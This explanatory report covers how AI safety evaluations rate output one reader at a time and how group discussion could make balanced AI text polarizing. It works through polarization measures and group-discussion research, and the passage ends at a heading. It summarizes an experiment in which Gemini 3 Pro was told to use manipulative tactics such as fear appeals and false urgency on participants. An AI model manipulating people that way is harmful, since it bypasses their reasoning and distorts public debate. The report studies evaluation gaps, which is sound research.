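# Single-reader safety evaluations and the harms that arise when people discuss AI output

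## What single-reader safety evaluations measure

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system, or a piece of text it has written, is likely to cause harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and academic and government groups run their own. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The report also warns that test conditions differ from real use.

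In most safety evaluations, one person reads a chatbot's reply and marks it safe or unsafe. Sometimes a second AI model does the marking, and sometimes a volunteer chats with the system and reports an opinion before and after. These are all single-reader evaluations, meaning that each person or model reads the output without contact with other readers.

Outside the laboratory, people share and discuss AI output. They forward a chatbot's summary of an immigration bill to relatives, read it out in a meeting, or argue about it online. A text that every reader finds harmless when reading alone could still leave a group more divided after its members discuss it. How far a passing grade on a safety evaluation rules this out depends on what the evaluation measures.

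### Human raters

The traditional method is to ask people to apply a rubric. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) documents one such exercise in unusual detail. Crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer in conversations of at most five turns. A different group of 123 people in the United States then each read the same 350 of these conversations and answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply in each one. Most annotation projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation. The researchers discarded the work of 19 raters because of its poor quality and kept that of the other 104.

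The questions fell into five groups: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their rating counted as "unsafe." Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe, and the rest were unsure.

Polarization enters the rubric in the last group, where the original question concerned "polarising topics and endorsements", that is, whether the reply engaged with a divisive subject or promoted a brand or celebrity. A rater can answer that by looking at the text. Later work on the dataset sometimes lists the criterion as "increased polarization", but to judge that, a rater would have to predict how a large number of people would react to the reply and then to one another. The DICES raters answered the original question, so their answers identify subject matter. They could fail a fair and careful reply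 about abortion and pass a bland one that later set people quarrelling about something nobody had thought divisive.

It is also unclear whose judgment should decide that a conversation is safe. Aroyo and colleagues also had trust-and-safety experts label the 350 conversations. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations, including 30% in which the expert saw a problem and the majority did not. The published dataset includes every rater's vote, gender, age group and ethnicity, so anyone can check whether objections cluster in one part of the population, which the majority vote alone would not show. However, disagreement about whether a reply is safe differs from disagreement about the issue the reply discusses.

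Safety evaluations could ask raters to consider how other people would respond. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) tried something close to this with AI-generated images. Its 637 annotators each reviewed about 50 images and rated, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. They consistently rated the harm to others higher. If those "others" resembled the annotators, these guesses were too high on average, since the annotators' own ratings show how harmful people like them found the images. This gives little reason to trust a rater's prediction of a group outcome. The study also did not ask how others would respond after discussing an image.

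### Models as judges

Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model apply the rubric. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) tested this practice on the DICES conversations in *Annotation alignment*. Their prompt told the model to treat a reply as unsafe if it was harmful, unfairly biased, misinforming or politically partisan, or if it "increases polarization". The model did have to forecast whether a reply would increase polarization, but its single score from 1 to 5 also covered the other four criteria.

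GPT-4, then a leading model, did well by the usual standard. Its ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average of 112 human raters (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.51 for the median individual rater. The average of three randomly chosen raters reached 0.72. When Movva and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, the averages of the two halves correlated at 0.95.

That last figure shows how stable the verdict of many isolated readers is. Adding more readers improves the estimate of how a reply strikes people who read it alone, but doesn't show what those people would do with the reply in a group. A model judge tuned to match the average has the same limit, however closely it matches. GPT-4 also did no better than chance when asked which of two racial groups had found a conversation less safe, a weakness that is relevant to polarization. GPT-4 is long superseded, and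 a newer model may well do better at that task, but its overall score would still be meant to match the judgments of people reading alone.

A safety score can also depend on what the judge knows about the reader. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another model score its safety from 1 to 7. This judge scored each answer once for a generic user and once with a particular user's profile. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with heavy debts, chronic illness or little support, the same advice scored about 5 ("safe") without the profile and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. The gap remained even when the question included up to five facts about the user.

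The study was exploratory, and Kempermann and colleagues did not validate their judge against human experts on any scale, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it appeared with all three models and in both subjects. A judge without context evidently assesses responses as if they were for an average user. However, each profile described one person, and a reader's friends, opponents and colleagues are also part of the context. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) similarly argued in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* that model judges are most useful for catching unsafe outputs, and less useful for risks that appear when people interact with a system or when many people use it.

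### One-on-one experiments

A more demanding method is to let people use the system and measure how it affects them. In the most developed recent example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. They define manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, as opposed to persuasion by facts and sound argument.

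In the part of the study on public policy, each participant first rated their opinion of a policy from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side. The researchers had told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these chats and had given it only the goal in the other half. Participants then rated their opinion again. They could also sign a petition and donate part of a cash bonus to a campaigning organization, and they believed both the petition and the donation were real. The studies of financial and health decisions followed the same plan, with investments and food supplements in place of policies.

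Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change in belief. Participants *strengthened* a belief if they started neutral or already agreed with the model's goal and then moved further toward it, say from 60 to 90. They *flipped* if they started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. On public policy, the model was more effective than the cards at changing beliefs and winning petition signatures. Its effects were largest in finance and smallest in health, and participants in India responded differently from those in the two Western countries.

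A separate model judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was explicitly instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet on public policy the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on participants. This is a serious problem for any method that grades the text alone, because the grade did not predict the effect even on the person reading it, and there is little reason to expect it to predict the effect on a group any better.

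The study clearly improves on rubrics because it records what people believed and did afterwards, but it still records each person separately. Akbulut and colleagues describe their evaluation as focused on "dyadic, individual-level interactions", meaning one person and one model, and acknowledge that it only partially addresses the manipulation of groups or society.

### How common each kind of test is

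Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed a way of sorting these methods that researchers still use. Their framework has three layers, each of which takes in more context:

- **Capability.** The test examines the system itself, mostly through its outputs. For misinformation, the question is how often a model states falsehoods.
- **Human interaction.** The test examines the people who use the system, for instance whether they come to believe the falsehoods.
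- **Systemic impact.** The test examines effects on institutions, the economy or the environment, such as a loss of trust in shared sources of news.

Rubric-based rating belongs mainly to the first layer, and the Gemini experiment to the second. Weidinger and colleagues put political polarization in the third, and noted that some harms are too small to detect in individual users but are clear across a whole system. They said this layer can also include small systems, such as a clinic, or a circle of friends and colleagues who come to trust a tool because they all use it. A group discussing an AI's answer would fit in this layer.

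Systemic impact is also the layer with the fewest tests. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported in an accompanying article, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, that 85.6% of the evaluations in their survey addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Rauh and colleagues extended the search to more than 200 evaluations published up to mid-December 2023 and found the same imbalance.

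These figures are three years old, and no newer survey appears to have repeated the count by layer. The nearest equivalent is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026), which reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 68% rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges with a model, 81% test only for risks that the designers specified in advance, and 79% report mainly a pass or fail rate. Only two looked for wholly unforeseen problems. These percentages aren't comparable with those of 2023, because the earlier survey also included experiments with human users, so the difference between 85.6% and 68% is not evidence of progress.

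Other work from 2026 suggests that this criticism still applies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes current practice as focused on isolated outputs, with human judges occasionally observing from outside, and proposes measuring what a person and a model can accomplish together. The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), published in October, still separates capability from human interaction and from broader systemic effects. Both shift the focus from the text towards the person using it.

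### What "polarization" can mean

Before asking whether a test misses polarization, one has to say which kind. Researchers use the word for several different things:

- **Group polarization** is the shift of a group's average opinion, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned.
- **Dispersion** is how widely opinions are spread, usually measured by the variance or its square root, the standard deviation.
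- **The partisan gap** is the distance between the average opinions of two political camps.
- **Affective polarization** is dislike and distrust of the opposing camp, as distinct from disagreement with it.

A related measure, stance extremity, is how far a person's answer lies from the midpoint of the scale, on whichever side.

These quantities can move in opposite directions in a single conversation. Suppose four people rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The two members of Party A start at 40 and 100, and the two in Party B at 20 and 80. All four read an AI-written summary of the proposal and discuss it. Afterwards, the members of Party A are at 80 and 90, and those of Party B are at 50 and 60. Each person also rates how warmly they feel towards the other party, again from 0 to 100.

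| Measure | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion of the group | 60 | 70 | Group polarization occurs |
| Standard deviation of opinions | 31.6 | 15.8 | Dispersion falls |
| Distance between party averages | 20 | 30 | Partisan gap grows |
| Average warmth towards the other party | 30 | 45 | Affective polarization falls |
| Average distance from the midpoint | 30 | 20 | Stance extremity falls |

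The group has moved further in the direction it already favoured, and the parties stand further apart on average. But the four people agree more closely than before, hold less extreme views and like each other better. It is defensible to say either that the discussion polarized them or that it didn't. A human or model rater asked whether a text "increases polarization" cannot know which of these outcomes to predict. Some of the outcomes are also more worrying than others, since many people would accept a somewhat wider partisan gap in return for less hostility.

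### Two kinds of harm that a single reader can miss

Some harms are present in the individual results but visible only when those results are combined. Suppose half of a population scores 40 on the same scale and half scores 60, and a text moves each reader three points further from the middle, to 37 and 63. A shift of three points in a hundred is too small for most readers to notice, and no rater would flag the text for it. The average opinion stays at 50, so an experiment that reported only the average change would find no effect. But the standard deviation rises from 10 to 13, an increase of 30%.

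The people in this example have not talked to each other. An evaluator with each participant's before-and-after answers can detect the change by comparing the spread of opinions with that of a control group. This would be a population-level evaluation, meaning that it measures a property of the group as a whole, and it would not need a new experiment. Akbulut and colleagues collected the right kind of answers, but they measured how many individuals moved towards the model's goal, not the spread of opinions.

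Other harms arise only if people discuss the output. A text might change no reader's opinion but give each side a new argument or grievance to bring to the next conversation. No way of combining the individual answers would reveal the resulting change, because participants answered before it happened. Detecting it requires an interaction-level evaluation, in which people see the output, talk to each other, and then report their views. The aim is to measure the discussion-dependent effect, which is the output's effect on people who discuss it minus its effect on people who do not.

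Developers could close much of the first gap by reanalysing data they already hold. They would have to recruit groups to close the second, which would cost more and raise harder statistical problems, since people who have talked to each other are no longer independent observations.

People used to discuss AI output mostly after someone shared it from a private chat, but some products now show it to a group directly. Microsoft announced group chats for Copilot in October 2025, and OpenAI announced a similar feature for ChatGPT in November, in which several people and the chatbot share one conversation. On X, users can tag the chatbot Grok in a public thread, where everyone can read and dispute its answer. People in these settings may see the output and other people's reactions at almost the same moment, so they may never read it alone, as a rater or test participant does.

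## How discussion could turn a harmless text into a polarizing one

Discussion often brings people's opinions closer together. Suppose four colleagues rate a carbon tax at 55, 60, 65 and 70 out of 100, and each then moves partway toward the others. They end up near 62.5, their original average, and disagree less. If all discussion worked this way, a text that didn't change the views of people who read it alone would be unlikely to polarize a group.

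Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013) proved in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization* that, in a standard model of opinion change, talking mostly to like-minded people is not enough to drive people apart. In this model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of it and their contacts' opinions. They measured disagreement by squaring the difference in opinion between each pair of contacts, weighting it by the strength of the tie, and adding up the results. Averaging never increases this total, even if people talk almost exclusively to others who agree with them.

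Averaging can still move a group's mean if one member refuses to compromise. If the colleague at 70 were replaced by one at 100 who never moves, the other three would drift towards 100. This is group polarization, even though the members' opinions move closer together. Turner and Smaldino, in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* (2020), prefer to explain polarization by stubborn extremists because they think the usual explanations rest on questionable assumptions about human psychology. An AI text could contribute by making one reader extreme and stubborn, but a one-on-one experiment would have a fair chance of detecting that. Such an experiment could miss more if the older psychological explanations are right.

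### Arguments that only some members know

According to persuasive-arguments theory, people take a position based on the balance of the arguments they know. Members of a like-minded group tend to know different arguments for the same side, so when they talk, each hears new reasons for a view they already hold. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued that this process is enough to explain group polarization. They were replying to Sanders and Baron, who thought that people shifted for social reasons and that arguments mainly helped those shifts along.

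Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used a simple example to show why it matters who knows what. A group of three must choose between options A and B. Seven arguments favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing. The group could start with this knowledge in several ways:

| Starting point | Each member knows | After a full exchange | Expected change |
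|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everything | 7 for A, 4 for B | 7 for A, 4 for B | Little, except perhaps more confidence |
| Each member knows a fair sample | 3 for A, 2 for B | 7 for A, 4 for B | Preference for A grows |
| Three of A's arguments are known to one member each | 5 for A, 4 for B | 7 for A, 4 for B | Weak preference for A grows |
| Six of A's arguments are known to one member each | 3 for A, 4 for B | 7 for A, 4 for B | Preference for B could switch to A |

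Stasser and Titus expected group polarization in the two middle cases. Every row has the same 11 arguments, so a rater who read them all on one page would give every group's material the same grade, although one group would barely change its mind and another might reverse its decision.

When everyone reads the same AI summary, the group moves towards the first row, where discussion has little to add, whereas a chatbot that gives each person a different answer moves it towards the second. On this theory, a group is safer if everyone reads the same text than if each person reads a different one, even if all the texts are equally balanced.

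That conclusion assumes that people say everything they know, and Stasser and Titus argued that they rarely do. Groups talk more about information that all their members have. They also talk more about information that supports what members already prefer, partly because it comes to mind more easily and partly because people in a debate expect each other to argue for their own side. In the last row of the table, members who start out preferring B would mostly discuss the arguments for B and might never find out that there are more for A. The student groups that Stasser and Titus studied usually chose the candidate who was ahead before they talked.

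The bias towards shared information can arise even if nobody prefers shared information. Larson's *A Working ABM Example*, a web page with a small simulation of group discussion, explains that only one member has to recall a fact for the whole group to hear it. If each person who knows a fact has a 50% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one person comes up half the time, while a fact known to four comes up 94% of the time. The chance that all four stay silent is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6%.

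Repetition also contributes to polarization. Group members repeat shared arguments more often than unshared ones, and people tend not to correct for having heard the same thing twice, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, proposed that attitudes become more extreme partly because people repeatedly state their own, and their two studies supported this. An AI text could start either kind of repetition by giving people something to talk about.

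### Other people's positions

Discussion may polarize a group even if nobody offers an argument. According to social comparison theory, people like to hold the views their group values at least as firmly as the average member does. Someone who rates a carbon tax at 65 may feel like a strong supporter until they learn that three friends rate it at 70, 75 and 80. They then raise their rating to regain their standing. If several members do this, the group's average rises. The psychologist Roger Brown suggested in 1965 that discussion shifts views both by pooling arguments and by revealing where everyone else stands.

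The effects of social comparison and new information are hard to separate because a friend's opinion is also evidence. If three sensible people support a policy more strongly than you do, they may know something you don't. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) objects that no study of social comparison he has seen controls for this.

Self-categorization theory, developed by the psychologist John Turner and his colleagues, is another explanation. In this theory, people who think of themselves as members of a group conform to what they see as its typical position, which depends on the rival group they have in mind. If the rivals are at the low end of an opinion scale, members converge on a position above their group's average, because that position best distinguishes them from the rivals. A group with rivals on both sides has no such reason to move away from its average.

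This suggests how a fair text could polarize readers. A summary with one paragraph on what Republicans think and another on what Democrats think could pass a rubric for bias and accuracy but still remind readers which side they belong to. The reminder might have little effect on someone reading alone and much more on someone about to discuss the issue with members of both parties. A summary organized by cost, fairness and effectiveness could present the same arguments without the reminder.

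The theories make conflicting predictions for mixed groups, as Vinokur and Burnstein pointed out in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978). When a group splits evenly into two camps, social comparison should widen the gap between them, because each camp tries to live up to its own side's values. Persuasive arguments should narrow it, because each camp hears the other's reasons for the first time. Vinokur and Burnstein's own experiments strongly supported narrowing. If that holds for AI output, the same text could polarize a like-minded group and depolarize a mixed one.

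### One-sided reading of a balanced text

The explanations above involve something passing from one person to another, but biased assimilation can begin before anyone speaks. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence for their side at face value and examine contrary evidence critically. They had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one indicating that it deters crime and one indicating that it doesn't. Supporters reported becoming more convinced that the death penalty deters crime, and opponents reported becoming less convinced.

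Researchers later studied how this happens. In Edwards and Smith's *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, searched harder for rebuttals, and judged those arguments weaker. Taber and Lodge found the same pattern for affirmative action and gun control in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). Their participants' attitudes also grew stronger afterwards, especially among people who already had strong views.

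Because these people were reading, a single-reader evaluation could in principle detect the effect if it reported the change for each side separately, not just the average.

Dandekar and colleagues added biased assimilation to their averaging model. Let *x* be a person's support for a position, from 0 to 1, and *s* the average support among the people and sources they hear from. The number *b* measures bias. If we leave out the extra weight that the full model lets people give their previous opinion, their new opinion is

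x^b · s / [x^b · s + (1 − x)^b · (1 − s)]

With *b* = 0, the person adopts *s*. As *b* rises, they give more weight to whatever agrees with them. For example, two readers with *b* = 2 might see balanced material (*s* = 0.5). The one who starts at 0.60 moves to 0.69 and then, after seeing the same material again, to 0.84. The other starts at 0.40 and moves to 0.31 and then 0.16. The balanced material has widened the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.68.

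When people influence each other, it takes less bias to drive them apart. Dandekar and colleagues considered two camps of equal size on opposite sides of the midpoint. Members are *h* times as likely to have contacts in their own camp as in the other, where *h* is greater than 1. If the bias *b* is at least 1, the camps move to opposite extremes, however close *h* is to 1. If *b* is less than 2/(*h* + 1), everyone ends up at the midpoint. In between, the camps settle into a lasting disagreement, which may be larger or smaller than the original one. When *h* is 4, for example, people reach agreement only if *b* is below 0.4.

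An isolated reader of balanced material, by contrast, drifts to an extreme only if *b* is above 1. A person with *b* exactly 1 would look stable in the simplified version above but end up at an extreme in the two-camp network, so a single-reader evaluation could miss this harm.

A model in which everyone has the same high bias *b* probably exaggerates the danger. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao returned to the question behind the death-penalty study. They separated people who went from a moderate view to a more extreme one from people who had been neutral and merely formed an opinion. Only the moderates' shift counted as genuine polarization, and it happened infrequently.

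### When moving apart is reasonable

Many psychologists have treated polarization as a failure of reasoning, but several economists and philosophers disagree. Their argument affects what an evaluator should count as harm.

Suppose that four people are each 50% confident that a policy works, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies raising this to 60%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 1.5. When the four compare notes, each should combine all the evidence, which gives odds of about 5 to 1, or 84%. They are all now more confident than any of them was before, and the evidence justifies this. *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Roux and Sobel, 2015) develops a formal model of this kind, in which groups make more extreme decisions than individuals because they are better informed.

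The rational defence of group polarization works only if people have separate pieces of evidence. If all four people got to 60% by reading the same AI summary, they have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 60% after hearing each other repeat it. People who fail to correct for the repetition will become more confident anyway.

People can also reasonably change their beliefs in opposite directions after reading the same thing. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) illustrates this with the death-penalty study. A hypothetical reader, Alice, is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime. She also thinks that most experts disagree with her and that researchers tend to find what they expect to find. When she reads one study on each side, she has a reason to distrust the one that contradicts her view. Under the probabilities the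 paper assigns, her confidence should rise to about 88%. Bob has the opposite beliefs, and his confidence should fall from 20% to about 12%.

Jern and colleagues claimed only that the results can't rule out that the original participants reasoned this way. They also proved that the same evidence can't move two people in opposite directions if they agree about what the evidence would look like under each hypothesis and have no differing background beliefs that affect its meaning. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, likewise argued that people can diverge in this way while evaluating the evidence without bias.

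People can often predict which way their opinions will shift. A student starting at a liberal university, for example, can expect to become more liberal. Under standard probability theory, a rational person shouldn't be able to predict the direction of such a shift, because anyone who expects future evidence to raise their confidence in a view should raise it now.

Dorst's solution relies on ambiguous evidence. Good arguments are easier to recognize than bad ones. Suppose a claim is 50% likely and you are about to hear an argument for it, which has an even chance of being good. The claim is 60% likely if the argument is good and 40% likely if it is bad. If the argument is good, your confidence that it is good rises from 50% to 90%. If it is bad, that confidence falls only to 40%, because you can't quite locate the mistake. On average you end up 65% confident that the argument is good, and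 therefore 53% confident of the claim. Each argument improves your accuracy on average, yet a long series of arguments for the same side will move you steadily towards that side.

Dorst calls the model speculative, and in it a reader who reliably finds every flaw feels no such pull. A language model can make a weak argument sound fluent and orderly. If fluency makes flaws harder to find, people who trade AI-written arguments with like-minded friends could polarize faster than people who trade clumsy ones, even if the arguments contain no false statement for a rater to mark.

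Limited memory may also cause polarization. Penn Today's *Polarization can happen even when rational people listen each other* describes simulations by the philosopher Daniel Singer, William Berger and colleagues, in which agents exchanged reasons but could remember only some of them. When agents kept the reasons that fit together best, groups could polarize even though everyone listened and shared sincerely.

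Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argued that polarization within or between groups need not reflect irrational individuals, but accepted that the echo chambers it can produce are often bad for collective reasoning. An evaluator who looked only for false claims, manipulative wording or gullible readers could find none of them, and the population could still become polarized.

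### The discussion-dependent effect

Every mechanism described so far can operate without AI. People also polarize after discussing newspaper articles, or after discussing an issue with no text. A group that becomes more extreme after talking about a chatbot's summary might have done so without reading it.

Comparing this group with people who read the summary alone doesn't solve the problem, because the difference could be due to the conversation. Comparing it with a group that discussed another text is better, but the difference then includes whatever the summary does to each reader before the discussion. An evaluator needs all four combinations:

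| | Read alone | Discussed |
|---|---|---|
| **AI text** | AI alone | AI discussed |
| **Control text** | control alone | control discussed |

The discussion-dependent effect is then

(AI discussed − control discussed) − (AI alone − control alone)

Each term is the result for one combination on the evaluator's chosen measure, such as dispersion or the partisan gap. Suppose stance extremity rises by 12 points among people who discuss the AI text and by 9 among people who discuss the control text. Among people who read alone, it rises by 3 points with the AI text and by 2 with the control. The effect is (12 − 9) − (3 − 2) = 2. Someone who looked only at the first group would attribute all 12 points to the AI, although only 2 depend on the combination of AI text and discussion.

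If a text has truly passed a single-reader test against the control, the second bracket is zero and only the difference between the two discussing groups remains. A negative value would mean that discussion made the AI text less polarizing relative to the control.

The effect being measured depends on the control text. A human-written summary of the same arguments would isolate the effect of the AI's wording, while an article on an unrelated subject would show the effect of reading about the issue at all. In either case, both sets of groups should then discuss the same issue, or a difference in topic could be mistaken for an effect of the text.

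### An illustration with pooled arguments

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how large the gap between reading and discussing could be under persuasive-arguments theory.

An AI summary gives four arguments for a policy and four against. A person's stance is the number of arguments they have in mind for the policy minus the number against it. A reader who leans in favour starts with a stance of +1. After reading, they remember two of the arguments in favour and one against, and these replace the arguments they had in mind before. Their stance is still +1, so a single-reader test shows no change.

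Now let several such readers meet, and assume that chance decides which arguments each of them remembers. If there are *n* arguments on one side and a reader remembers *k* of them, the probability that the reader has forgotten a particular argument is 1 − *k*/*n*. The probability that all *m* readers have forgotten it is (1 − *k*/*n*)^*m*. On average, therefore, the group can still assemble

n(1 − (1 − k/n)^m)

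arguments on that side. The results below follow from this formula, with adjustments for who speaks. They give the stance of a member who leans in favour.

| Situation | Arguments for | Arguments against | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads alone | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Four like-minded readers say everything | 4(1 − 0.5^4) = 3.75 | 4(1 − 0.75^4) = 2.73 | +1.02 |
| Four like-minded readers voice only supporting arguments | 3.75 | 1 | +2.75 |
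| Two readers on each side voice only their own side's arguments | 4(1 − 0.5^2) = 3 | 4(1 − 0.75 × 0.5^2) = 3.25 | −0.25 |
| Four like-minded readers of different outputs say everything | 20(1 − 0.9^4) = 6.88 | 20(1 − 0.95^4) = 3.71 | +3.17 |

When four like-minded readers share everything, they recover most of the summary, including its arguments against the policy, and their stance hardly changes. Eight readers would recover nearly all of it, and their stance would fall to +0.38. In this example, open discussion of a shared, balanced text is harmless, and in larger groups it moderates people's views.

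When members speak selectively, each one hears almost every argument in favour but knows only the one opposing argument they happened to remember, so the stance rises from +1 to +2.75.

The same behaviour has the opposite effect in the mixed group. The two supporters pool three arguments for the policy on average, and the two opponents pool three against. A supporter also remembers one opposing argument, which the opponents may or may not have mentioned, so a supporter ends up with 3.25 opposing arguments on average. This puts supporters at −0.25 and opponents at +0.25. The gap between the sides has shrunk from 2 to 0.5, and supporters now lean slightly against the policy while opponents lean slightly for it.

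In the last row, a chatbot answers each person differently. Each output is still balanced, with four arguments per side, but the chatbot draws them at random from 20 on each side. Every reader stays at +1 when alone. Members now rarely remember the same arguments, so most of what each one says is new to the others, and the stance reaches +3.17 even though nobody withholds anything.

The four-way comparison measures how much more discussion shifts readers of the AI output than readers of the control. If the control is a human-written summary with the same eight arguments and everyone speaks selectively, both discussing groups move to +2.75 and both sets of solitary readers stay at +1. The discussion-dependent effect is then zero, even though both discussing groups polarize strongly. If the AI instead gives varied outputs, the control is one shared summary, and everyone speaks openly, the effect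 is (3.17 − 1.02) − (1 − 1) = +2.15. The variety of the outputs causes this effect, and four different newspaper articles could produce it too.

The example depends heavily on what people remember. It assumes that readers can hold only three arguments while they read but remember everything they hear in discussion. If they later went back to remembering two arguments for and one against, every like-minded group would return to +1. It is also unclear whether people forget opposing arguments more readily than supporting ones. Edwards and Smith found that people spend longer on opposing arguments, which might make them easier to remember. But the result would be similar if people remembered these arguments and dismissed them.

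Counting arguments is also crude. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness influence how far groups shift. If one vivid argument outweighs the rest, all four readers may remember that one, and pooling what they remember will add little. The example also ignores the arguments readers bring from elsewhere. The more of the summary they already know, the less it can change their conversation.

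The largest shift depends most on the assumption that the chatbot gives different people different arguments. If it gave everyone the same four arguments per side in slightly different words, the shift would drop from +3.17 to +1.02. A developer could check this without recruiting discussion groups by asking the chatbot the same question many times, from many accounts, and counting the distinct arguments.

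## Experiments on human discussion without AI

Psychologists have run experiments on group discussion since the early 1960s. In most of them, researchers record people's opinions, let them talk, and record their opinions again. These experiments fill in the control row of the four-way comparison. They show how far opinions move when people simply talk, and how much the result depends on the group, the topic and the rules of the conversation. They can't show that AI output polarizes anyone, because they don't include any.

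### The first experiments

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked people to advise characters who faced a risky choice. One character, Mr. A, was an electrical engineer with a modest but secure job and an offer from a new company that might fail. Participants chose the lowest chance of success, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, at which they would tell him to take the new job. They answered alone and then agreed on an answer as a group.

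Stoner found that discussion led to riskier advice in 12 of 13 groups, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000). Earlier research had suggested that groups make more moderate decisions than individuals. Later researchers found that individuals' own answers also became riskier after discussion, and in some studies the change was still there two to six weeks later.

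Psychologists called this the "risky shift", but the name was too narrow. Stoner reported in 1968 that on questions where people lean towards caution, discussion makes groups more cautious. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni then found the same pattern in political attitudes, where risk plays no part, in a 1969 study of 140 male secondary school students in France. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), which repeats the procedure with simulated participants, describes how people rated their opinions alone, discussed them until they agreed on a position, and then rated them alone again. The students became more favourable to President de Gaulle and more hostile to Americans. Moscovici and Zavalloni named the effect group polarization.

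The last private rating matters because a group's decision can be more extreme than its members' average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three people rate a policy at 80 and two rate it at 20. Their average is 56, but if they vote and adopt the majority's number, the group's answer is 80. Psychologists call this difference a choice shift. An evaluator who asked groups for a joint verdict on an AI text could mistake a choice shift for a change of opinion.

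In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop sorted American high school students by racial prejudice and had them discuss racial issues with students whose level of prejudice was similar to their own. The gap between the more prejudiced and less prejudiced students grew. Because the two sets of students moved in opposite directions on the same questions, an evaluator who looked only at the average across all the students could have missed most of the change.

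### How well the finding has held up

Many other researchers found group polarization during the 1970s, and the debate moved on to its causes. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) covered 21 articles with 33 separate effects. It compared the two main theories, persuasive arguments and social comparison, and concluded that both contribute but that arguments tend to have larger effects. Arguments seem to matter most when a question has a correct answer and people respond privately. Social comparison seems to matter more when the question is a matter of judgment, people respond publicly, and the group wants to get along. If so, a chatbot's answer might affect an engineering meeting mainly through the arguments it supplies, and a family group chat mainly by prompting relatives to say where they stand.

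The early work extended beyond American students and Stoner's dilemmas. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* summarizes eleven experiments, most of them from West Germany, on risk, probability estimates and negotiating positions. An effect that appears in several countries, with different questions and procedures, is unlikely to be a fluke.

The size of the polarization effect is much less certain. Isenberg reviewed published articles, and journals have long preferred positive results. Most of the experiments also predate preregistration, the practice of publishing an analysis plan before collecting data, so researchers had more freedom to choose an analysis that gave a positive result. The published effects are probably larger than the true ones, which makes them a poor benchmark for evaluators to use for how much a group normally polarizes.

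People's answers may also change when they are asked the same question twice, even without a conversation in between. Kuhn and Lao's work on attitudes towards the death penalty suggested that thinking about a contentious issue can be enough to make some people's views more extreme. A before-and-after study needs a comparison group to separate that effect from the effect of talking.

In the first of two studies, Brauer and colleagues varied how often each member of a group spoke about an issue and how often that person heard others speak about it. People who stated their view more often became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members picked up and repeated each other's arguments. Because the researchers controlled how often each person spoke, the difference must have come from the discussion, which makes this some of the clearest evidence that talking causes people's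 views to become more extreme.

It is less clear how well these results apply online, where people are most likely to discuss AI output. Sia and colleagues found in 2002 that groups polarized more when members couldn't see or identify each other. Members of these groups offered more new arguments and engaged in more one-upmanship. In the same year, Taylor and MacDonald studied a more realistic online discussion that ran for two weeks, and found less polarization than laboratory results would suggest. Experiments with short exchanges between strangers may overstate polarization among people who keep talking, but two studies from 2002 are weak evidence about today's group chats.

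### Mock juries and the choice of scale

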